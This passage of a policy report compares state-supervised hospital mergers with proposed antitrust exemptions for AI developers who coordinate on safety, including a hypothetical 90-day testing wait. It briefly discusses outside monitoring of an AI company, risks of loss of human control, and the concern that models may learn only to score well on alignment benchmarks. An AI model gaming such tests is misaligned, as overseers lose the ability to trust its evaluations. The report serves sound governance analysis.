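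Virginia legislators have considered an end date for Ballad's conditions. The House voted 81–15 in February 2026 for a bill by Delegate Patrick Hope, according to PRIA's *VA HB300* (2026). The House version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 300* (2026) would end the conditions on June 30, 2028, and have the health commissioner supervise the price limits for five more years. Ballad would reimburse at most $200,000 a year of the cost, less than a quarter of the current supervision budget. Checking prices alone should cost less than checking 49 conditions, but a fixed cap on reimbursement could still leave the state short of money in a complicated dispute.

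Ballad supported this bill more openly. Citizen Portal's *Virginia bill extends oversight window for hospital cooperative agreements* (2026), an automated summary of a February hearing, reports that a Ballad manager spoke in favor of the bill. It also reports that the sponsor said Ballad could save about $5 million a year in compliance costs and spend it on access for patients. The savings would equal about a sixth of Ballad's 2025 operating income, but the bill did not require Ballad to spend them on patients.

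A Senate substitute was tougher in several ways. As drafted for the Virginia General Assembly, it would have:

- kept Virginia's conditions in force until Tennessee's certificate expired, if that happened after June 2028
- passed the price limits on to a buyer if Ballad sold nearly all its Virginia assets without restoring competition
- allowed penalties of up to $50,000 for each violation of the price limits
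- let the state recover more than $200,000 a year if it gave notice

The provision on buyers would cover a sale like Mission's. Both versions of the Virginia bill would also keep the price limits in place for the full five years, even if a new hospital opened. But a Senate committee voted 15–0 on February 26 to carry the bill over to 2027, according to BillTrack50's *VA HB300* (2026).

If Virginia keeps its agreement and Tennessee's expires, the two states will supervise their parts of Ballad's system differently. Ballad's three largest hospitals are all in Tennessee. Once Tennessee's price limits end, Ballad could raise prices there while obeying Virginia's limits at its smaller hospitals in that state. MaineHealth's prices followed a similar pattern when Maine regulated only the hospital that MaineHealth had acquired.

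### Comparing ways to end supervision

States can end supervision in several ways, and Tennessee's law combines three of them.

| Method | Example | Protection afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | MaineHealth, 2015 | None | The hospital can wait for the date |
| Repeal | Benefis and Mission | None | The hospital can lobby for it |
| Continued price limits | Ballad, from 2028 | Prices only, for a limited time | Quality may suffer, and prices can rise later |
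| Easier entry | Ballad's area, from 2028 | Competition, if a new hospital opens | The region may not attract one |
| Forced separation | In Ballad's terms, but unused | Two competing systems, if it works | Slow, expensive and disruptive |

A fixed expiry date at least forces a state to consider how supervision will end before it approves a merger. It could work if regulators had good reason to expect new competition by that date, such as a fast-growing local population, but Maine's six-year limit applied whatever happened in the market. A legislature can also change the date, so a long certificate gives patients little security if the hospital is politically influential.

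Continued price limits are the easiest protection to add, because the rules and the data already exist. They work best if they cover the whole system and bind any buyer. To reduce the risk to quality, a state could also keep a few quality measures, with penalties for poor results. Tennessee kept none of its COPA quality measures.

Forced separation is the only method that directly restores the competition the merger removed, and it becomes harder every year. A state that wants to keep this option has to prepare for it from the start. West Virginia required Huntington's St. Mary's Medical Center to remain a free-standing general hospital for at least seven years after the merger. Such a condition keeps a hospital's services together, so another owner could run it as a competitor. But it also prevents some of the savings from combining services, which hospitals usually give as a reason for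 merging.

A state could also make the end of supervision depend on competition instead of a date. Regulators might keep price and quality rules in force until independent hospitals treated, say, 25% of the area's commercially insured patients for two years in a row. This would prevent the presence of one small hospital from ending supervision of a whole system. It would also give the merged hospital a reason to tolerate a competitor, since losing some patients would free it from regulation. But in a region too small for two systems, supervision might never end, and the state would have to keep monitoring the hospital for decades.

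## The antitrust problem AI developers face and the exemptions proposed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between separate companies, poses a greater antitrust risk than merger law to AI developers who coordinate on safety.

That risk became concrete in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, urged companies to improve their models more slowly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down that would make their subscriptions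 less valuable.

### Types of coordination and their antitrust risk

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few types, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se," whatever the justification.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, surveyed the ways developers could work together. The ratings in the table broadly follow his analysis.

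| Type of coordination | Example | Antitrust risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on threats | Warning competitors about an attack or a safety failure | Low | Revealing prices or release dates |
| Joint testing | Testing each other's models for dangerous abilities | Low | Learning a competitor's plans from its unreleased models |
| Common standards | Agreeing how to measure a dangerous ability | Low to moderate | Using the standard to exclude smaller competitors |
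| Common limits | Agreeing not to train or release models above a certain level of ability | High | Binding commitments and penalties |
| Coordinated pause | Agreeing to stop some development for a time | High | Binding commitments and penalties |

Distillation is one reason developers want to share information. A company distills a model by collecting the model's answers and training a cheaper copy on them. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so sharing information about suspicious accounts with competitors would help it recognize such a campaign. Developers could do this without revealing prices or future products.

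A common standard is also fairly safe if it covers only how developers test their models, because each can still decide what to release. If they also agree to withhold every model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell.

### Why limits and pauses look like output restrictions

An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to produce or sell less. Cartels use it instead of fixing prices, because scarcity raises prices. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se because they are so likely to harm competition. A coordinated pause in AI development has the form of an output restriction, whatever its purpose.

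Some less dramatic plans also raise antitrust problems. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes developers giving a powerful new model only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese labs cannot distill it. If several developers have comparable models, this works only if all of them do it, because a Chinese lab needs access to only one of the models. The developers would therefore have to agree to restrict their sales.

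The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it. Other developers then stop work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is low, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
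- Developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat this as illegal per se.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- A law requires the pause. Developers who obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause needs commitments, verification and penalties to be credible, because without them each developer will suspect the others of continuing development. But those terms are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors.

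Developers could lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

Some safety arguments can still succeed under that ruling. Developers who test models together could argue that customers want safer products and that joint testing helps each company offer one. But the case for a pause rests mostly on protecting people who may never buy the product. To allow a pause, a court would have to accept that competition itself had become too dangerous.

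Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause after a failed test more leniently because the possible harm is so unusual. Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they had little experience with, or where competitors must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. Lack of experience is the more promising argument here, since AI companies can release models without agreeing to slow down.

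### How real the obstacle is

Felstead's 2025 paper concludes that most safety cooperation, including joint testing, incident reports and shared research, is probably already lawful under the rule of reason. On this view, fear of lawsuits prevents more useful work than the law itself does. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and even winning may take years in court.

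There is some direct evidence of this fear. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Just Security, he testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. If companies avoid even discussing the problem, they are being much more cautious than Felstead's analysis suggests they need to be.

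But most of the evidence comes from the companies and from people who want to change the law. The Just Security article was written by people who had developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. A company that does not want to help its competitors may use antitrust law as an excuse.

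Developers have also cooperated without an exemption. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the tests. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

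The subscribers' lawsuit gives companies a better reason to worry. Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If a court accepted this reasoning, even asking for permission would carry a legal risk. These are only allegations, and publicly supporting a slowdown may fall well short of agreeing to one.

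Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse." According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. A slowdown could protect them even if their motives were sincere, since developers already ahead would face less pressure to improve their products.

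### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

The quickest remedy would be for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain how they would treat safety coordination. The agencies issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research projects that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Neither would help much if most leading AI developers joined the same agreement, so Felstead wants new guidelines with specific protection for safety research.

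In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several research groups asked them to address AI. After Senator Schiff introduced his bill in July, Just Security reported that the agencies had not yet issued guidance on AI security. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a statutory exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications."

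Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how its antitrust division would probably respond to a specific plan. A review often takes months, so it would suit a detailed agreement prepared well in advance but is less useful to researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw.

Guidance and review letters describe what federal enforcers intend to do, but they do not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Neither would have prevented the subscribers from suing in September.

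### Safe harbors for research and cybersecurity

Congress has already given some collaborations more protection than guidance can. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies can also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. If joint research cost customers $60 million, for example, the companies would owe $60 million rather than $180 million.

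Joint testing would probably qualify, but a coordinated pause might not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. According to Just Security, the act is a poor fit for urgent work because its protection generally depends on a formal contract.

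The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a stronger model. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes. The Justice Department and the FTC had said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the exemption 20 months later.

This protection has depended on Congress renewing the law. In February 2026, Congress extended it only through the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft AI bill from June that would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035.

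### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would apply the cybersecurity model to AI. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), emphasizes foreign distillation attacks, but the bill covers much more.

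The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* exempts two activities from antitrust law:

- sharing information or assistance to deal with a covered AI security risk
- agreeing to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk

The bill covers risks that include theft by certain foreign countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over an AI system. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers, so it could protect a coordinated pause in training as well as a delayed release. An earlier version, Representative Bob Latta's June amendment in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected the exchange of information to coordinate delays, while the July bill protects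 the agreements themselves.

Before starting a coordinated delay, companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the same day. The department must keep the notice secret and can use it only to seek an injunction.

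A company that relies on the exemption in court must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill allows other purposes to play an insubstantial part. Suppose three developers delay their next models by four months to fix a security flaw, and their emails show that they also hoped to save money on computing. They would have to convince the court that the savings were an insubstantial part of their purpose.

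This burden should discourage abuse, but it also limits the protection. The exemption is a defense companies raise after someone sues them, so they could still face a long and expensive case. The subscribers could have filed their September lawsuit even if the bill had been law.

The attorney general could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defense, and could also stop coordination that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies acted in good faith. But the bill has no equivalent of the balancing test for a COPA, so if the companies proved their defense and the delay reduced risk, the government could not stop it merely because it harmed customers too much.

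Another gap in the bill is that its explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information. An agreement to fix prices would still fall outside the exemption for delays, because it is not a limit on developing or releasing AI. But if developers agreed that each would release a risky model only to its own approved group of customers, they would be both limiting its release and dividing the market. A court would then have to decide whether safety was their exclusive purpose.

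Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. But they would work best if someone outside the agreement knew about it. Because the notices are secret, customers might not learn of a delay unless the companies announced it, and the Justice Department would have to detect most abuses itself.

In its bill summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics (AIP) recorded only the bill's introduction in the Senate. AIP recorded the same for the House version, which had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

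### A legal requirement to slow down

If Congress required developers to slow down, they would not need an antitrust exemption to comply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a wait would avoid the antitrust problem because each company would be following the law, not an agreement with its competitors. If companies agreed among themselves to wait 180 days instead, the extra time would still carry antitrust risk. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

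### How the federal remedies compare with a COPA

| Remedy | Who approves | Who supervises | What it protects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | State officials | The state, continuously | The merger or collaboration that the state approved | As long as the certificate and active supervision continue |
| Agency guidance | Nobody | Nobody, beyond ordinary enforcement | Nothing in court; it only signals what federal enforcers will do | Until the agencies change it |
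| Joint research law | Nobody; companies notify the agencies | Nobody, beyond ordinary enforcement | Joint research, from per se treatment and triple damages | No end date |
| Schiff bill | Nobody; companies notify the Justice Department before a delay | Nobody, though the attorney general can seek an injunction | Sharing information and coordinated delays for security | No end date |

Hospitals face the main test for a COPA before they merge. Under the Schiff bill, developers could act immediately and would have to justify their actions only if someone sued them.

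The bill lets developers act immediately, which is valuable if a model turns out to be dangerous. COPA approval can be slow, and Tennessee and Virginia took nearly two years to approve the Ballad merger. But the bill doesn't require regular checks on whether a delay is still necessary, so developers could agree to an open-ended pause that nobody would have to review. A COPA requires regular review, although some states have done it badly.

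### Why someone might turn to a state

Federal officials gave little sign of granting an exemption in September 2026. Fortune reported that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Saunders (2026, *AIPolitics 29*) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, an architect of the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told developers to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission.

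Encouragement from politicians does not protect a company from a private lawsuit. The September complaint alleges that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down.

A state could offer protection without waiting for Congress, because state-action immunity also blocks private suits under federal antitrust law. For the immunity to apply, the state would have to actively supervise the agreement, which the Schiff bill does not require. This approach could appeal to people who want developers to coordinate but do not trust them to decide the terms alone.

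Congress could still prevent states from authorizing and supervising safety agreements between AI developers. The draft bill from June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A similar law could have that effect, depending on its wording.

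## What the hospital record implies for a state AI safety certificate

Nobody appears to have proposed a COPA for AI developers. The closest ideas would have a state vouch for individual companies, whereas a COPA approves an agreement between competitors.

Hyperdimensional's *Putting private governance into action* suggests that a state should license private organizations to set safety standards. Developers could volunteer to be certified by one of these organizations, which would audit them once a year. California's SB 813 has a similar design. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill would give companies that prove they meet safety standards some immunity from legal claims over possible harms. That immunity would help a developer whose model injured someone, but it wouldn't protect developers accused of agreeing with each other to slow down.

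An article in Lawfare comes closer. It proposes a self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight, partly so that developers can coordinate without breaking antitrust law. But this industry organization would do most of the regulating itself.

The comparison with COPAs is therefore new, and no state has tested it. It is based on the hospital record and one recent inspection of an AI company.

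### A 90-day wait

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, build the strongest AI models in the country. They agree that whenever one of them finishes a model much stronger than its last, it will spend 90 days testing the model for dangerous behavior before using it to help build the next one. During that time, the company can still sell its products and do research with older models. The three ask a state to approve and supervise the agreement so that customers cannot sue them under federal antitrust law.

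Ninety days is the top of the range that Amodei has proposed for a legal requirement.

### Application

The state would first need a law declaring that the legislature means to replace competition over the pace of AI development with regulation. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the Albany hospitals, a general power to promote AI safety would not be enough.

Alder, Birch and Cedar would then supply nearly all the evidence, as the hospitals did. Because their existing products would stay on sale, the developers could also claim to foresee no harm, as Mountain States and Wellmont did.

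A state could check that claim with a rough calculation. Because researchers can carry on with the old model during the wait, the next model arrives less than 90 days late:

delay = 90 days × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

Suppose the old model lets Alder's researchers work 1.5 times as fast as they could without AI. If the new model lets them work twice as fast as they could without AI, the delay is 22.5 days. If it lets them work three times as fast, the delay is 45 days. The wait therefore has the most effect after the largest jumps in ability, which is what its supporters want.

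The result depends on figures that only the companies have, and even they do not know them well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic in 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but an applicant could offer the state either one. Using 12 as the new-model speed in the formula gives a delay of 79 days.

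The state would also have to ask whether the companies could get the same benefit without an agreement. A company can wait on its own with little antitrust risk. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If Alder already waited 14 days, the state should count only the 76 days that the agreement would add.

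The companies can reasonably reply that a company waiting alone for three months may lose its customers to a competitor that does not wait. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a real chance to deliberate. The gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days its chief executive wants for every company is consistent with that view, though one company's choice does not prove it.

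AI developers have a better case than hospitals for limiting competition. Competition between hospitals tends to hold down prices and improve care, so a COPA replaces competition that was already helping patients. Competition between AI developers gives them much less reason to prevent harm to people who never buy their products than to serve their customers. A state could reasonably accept somewhat slower product development in return for less risk to everyone.

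The evidence for the benefit of 90 days of testing is weaker than the evidence for Ballad's promises. Those promises came with dollar amounts, and auditors could trace the spending. But testing might find nothing, or find a flaw that nobody can fix in that time.

### Terms

The wait starts when a model is "much stronger" than the last, so officials would need a way to measure strength. If they set the trigger at a 10-point improvement on a score that combines many tests, Birch could finish three models in a row, each 4 points better than the one before, without triggering the wait. The third would still be 12 points stronger than the model Birch started with. Mission Health's cost cap had a similar weakness, since the hospital could lower its measured costs by raising outpatient prices.

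Borderline figures would cause trouble even without such tactics. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The estimates were uncertain, so this doesn't show bad faith, but it does show why a company should not decide whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

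"Help build" is just as hard to define. An AI model can write code for its successor, produce training data, grade another model's answers or suggest experiments. If Birch's engineers may use the new model for customer software but not for research, the same people will switch between permitted and forbidden uses all day.

The terms must also settle which parts of each company they cover. When Maine regulated only the hospital that MaineHealth had acquired, prices rose sharply at the system's flagship hospital. If the certificate covered Cedar's American laboratories but not its overseas subsidiary, Cedar could copy the new model to the subsidiary on the first day, run experiments there for three months and bring the results back on day 91. Its reports on the American laboratories would still be accurate. Cedar could also use a contractor or a part-owned startup. Evasion would be easier for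 Cedar than for a hospital system, which needs a second hospital with real patients.

### Monitoring

Officials could check a wait more directly than a price. They would need to know when Alder finished the model, who used it and for what, which complete computer records could show. To check a price, they have to estimate what a competitor would have charged.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available evidence of how much an outside supervisor can learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, including training measures, computing figures, test scores for internal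 models and forecasts for a future model.

This access let METR learn things that outsiders could not have known. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that the overall rate of progress had hardly changed, but that the scores of internal models rule this out. METR's best estimate, which still had a wide margin of error, was that the rate had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

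Anthropic could also decline individual requests from METR, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. A supervisor of the 90-day wait would need that check to see whether Alder had spent the time testing its new model or rushing ahead with the old one.

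Everyone else saw much less because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

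That is a serious reason, and it would apply more strongly to the certificate. If the state published Alder's research methods, Birch and Cedar would read them too. The three would be sharing the kind of information that antitrust law tries to keep competitors from sharing, and development might speed up. But secrecy removes a check that worked on Ballad. KFF Health News could recalculate Ballad's score because Tennessee's measures and weights were public, whereas nobody outside can do the same for METR's conclusion.

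METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. In its later assessment, METR saw far more but could publish a smaller share of what it saw.

A state could make full access a condition of a certificate's immunity, which would give it a large advantage over METR, which saw only what Anthropic allowed. A company that refused a request would risk losing its legal protection. Tennessee already lets its Monitor inspect any Ballad document that is not legally privileged.

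Independence would be harder to secure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for the outsiders the company works with, including that they hold no equity in it. Even so, METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. State inspectors with the right skills would get similar offers, at salaries a state could not match.

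The work would require few people. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If each of the three developers triggered the wait twice a year, six assessments of that size would occupy three or four specialists full time. Virginia employs two people to supervise Ballad. The money would not burden AI companies, but a legislature could still divert it, as West Virginia's did when it halved its hospital regulator's funding.

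Time is a tighter constraint. METR published 85 days after it started work. A supervisor who started on the first day of the wait and worked at the same pace would finish five days before it ended. Ballad's yearly review isn't finished until almost a year after the fiscal year ends, so a state that copied that schedule would deliver its findings long after the new model had begun building the next one.

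### Counting tests instead of safety

Tennessee once gave Ballad 15 points out of 100 just for reporting certain quality measures, many of which had worsened. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by giving Alder credit for running 400 tests or filing a long risk report.

It is also harder to avoid with AI. Officials could have scored Ballad's infection rates, since the figures existed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

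A state could therefore verify that Alder waited and ran tests without knowing whether anyone was safer. It could partly address this by having independent experts plant hidden flaws in copies of a model and record how many Alder's staff find. If Alder finds 3 of 20, its clean result on the real model means little. A good score would still not prove that the tests catch flaws the experts had not thought of.

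### Amendment

Ballad negotiated most changes to its terms with the state, and the patients and employers who would bear the cost had no part in those negotiations.

The three developers would soon have reasons to ask for changes too. If a foreign company released a better model, the developers might ask the state to cut the wait from 90 days to 30. Officials who depended on them for technical advice would find it hard to refuse.

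The changes that helped Ballad usually loosened its obligations, but AI developers could profit more from a tighter rule. If the wait grew to 180 days, Alder could sell its current model for longer before replacing it, and could describe the change as extra caution, so officials should be as suspicious of a longer wait as of a shorter one.

The companies might also ask to broaden the certificate, for example to let them release their models on the same day so that testers could compare them. Customers would then lose the benefit of companies racing to release first. South Carolina's health department let Prisma Health stretch its certificate in a similar way until a competitor sued.

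### Exit: agreements and mergers

Ending a hospital's certificate does not bring back the competitor that the merger removed. If the 90-day certificate ended, Alder, Birch and Cedar would still be separate companies with their own models, staff and customers, and each could stop waiting the next day.

The state's threat to end an AI safety agreement would be more believable than Tennessee's threat to break up Ballad, because an AI regulator could end the agreement by sending a letter.

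The state would also keep its bargaining power after approval, because developers would need immunity for as long as they kept coordinating. If the supervisor lost its staff and supervision lapsed, developers could be sued, so they would have a reason to want competent supervision.

A fixed expiry date, which in Maine only released a merged hospital from regulation, would end the developers' agreement along with the supervision.

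Some effects could outlast the agreement. Alder's staff would still know what they had learned about Birch's unreleased models. Managers who had met every month to discuss the wait might stay in touch and discuss prices or release dates. Asheville's two hospitals agreed to collaborate in a limited way in 1995 and merged three years later.

The effect on companies outside the agreement is harder to predict. While the three companies in the agreement wait, the others have time to catch up. But if the three share safety research with each other, or large customers start to insist on certified developers, a fourth company could fall further behind, and it would still be behind after the certificate ended.

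### One state and a worldwide industry

A hospital cannot move to a state with easier rules, but an AI developer might be able to choose which state supervises it. If one state demanded full access and offered only a short-term certificate, Alder, Birch and Cedar could apply in another that asked for less. States that want data centers and jobs might compete by offering more lenient terms.

Most of the harms and benefits of an AI safety certificate would also fall outside the state that issued it. When Tennessee approved the Ballad merger, its own residents were among those who would pay if prices rose. A state with 3% of the country's population would bear about 3% of the national losses from slower AI and receive a similarly small share of any reduction in risk, so its officials would have little reason to weigh the two correctly for everyone else.

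The reach of one state's immunity is uncertain. In *Parker v. Brown*, the Supreme Court upheld California's raisin program even though most of the raisins were shipped out of state. But those raisins were grown in California, while the AI companies would be asking one state to approve research done in several others and abroad. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can enforce their own states' antitrust laws as well as bring federal cases. State-action immunity would probably not stop a suit under another state's law or an investigation overseas.

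States are already regulating the largest developers in other ways. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* points to frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois, and calls the trend "reverse federalism." The company still thinks a national framework would be best. Several states could issue matching certificates, but their supervision could later diverge. Tennessee and Virginia began supervising Ballad under similar rules but may stop on different dates.

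### The case for granting a certificate

States have sometimes made powerful companies do something costly for years. Montana's revenue cap on Benefis Health is the best evidence that such supervision can work. Benefis could not easily disguise its revenue, and the cap kept prices competitive while it lasted. The price results from Chun and colleagues also suggest that supervision can work.

A 90-day wait has some of the features that helped in Montana. It is a single numerical limit, and officials could apply it to the whole company. It also ends on its own, so a mistaken wait would do less lasting damage than a bad merger.

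Refusing a certificate would also have worse consequences than it would have had for hospitals. If Tennessee had refused the Ballad merger, the region would have kept two competing hospital systems. If a state refuses Alder, Birch and Cedar, they may race ahead with models they think are unsafe, or coordinate informally without supervision. A certificate would put that coordination in writing and let officials reject it.

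Supporters can add that dangerous models will already exist by the time anyone can measure safety perfectly. Airlines and drug companies accepted regulation before anyone could measure every risk, and delaying those models would at least allow time in which better measures might appear.

### The case against

The strongest objection is that Montana regulated prices, and safety is more like quality. States had some success in holding down hospital prices because they could measure them, but they did much worse with quality, which is harder to measure. Ballad's A grade and the possible rise in deaths after COPA mergers are warnings. A regulator of AI safety would have even less to measure. Great Falls suggests that a state could make developers wait, but it gives no reason to think that waiting would make anyone safer.

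There were also few successes, and Benefis is the only clear one. States struggled to supervise hospitals even though hospitals are a familiar business with decades of public data. METR's experts had unusual access to one AI company, but their estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3.

Critics also object to letting the leading companies design the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slower pace, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Under a COPA-style law, the state would make the final decision, but the applicants would write the first draft of the agreement and provide the facts.

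A certificate would also block private lawsuits, which have sometimes caught problems that officials missed. It could make a stronger law less likely, since legislators might think the problem was already being handled. A law that applied to every developer would prevent companies from avoiding the wait by declining to sign.

Finally, a 90-day wait may be too short for the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. U.S. states cannot negotiate such an agreement. People who share Lifland's view could still welcome the wait as a start, but it would be a poor reason to give up antitrust protection.

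### Rules for a state that went ahead

The measurement objection has no full answer yet. It is strongest against a certificate that promises safety in general and weakest against one that covers a short, specific action officials can observe. A state that granted the narrower kind could still avoid most of the failures of hospital certificates.

In the table, "evidence" means that researchers or public records have documented the problem in hospitals or at an AI company. "Analogy" means that a hospital case suggests the rule, but nobody has shown that it would help with AI. Even the rules marked "evidence" are untested in an AI certificate.

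| Rule | Hospital failure behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every affiliate, contractor and overseas site that can use the model | MaineHealth's prices rose at the hospital the state did not regulate | Evidence from price studies |
| End the agreement on the day supervision ends | Prices jumped after three states stopped supervising merged hospitals | Evidence from price studies |
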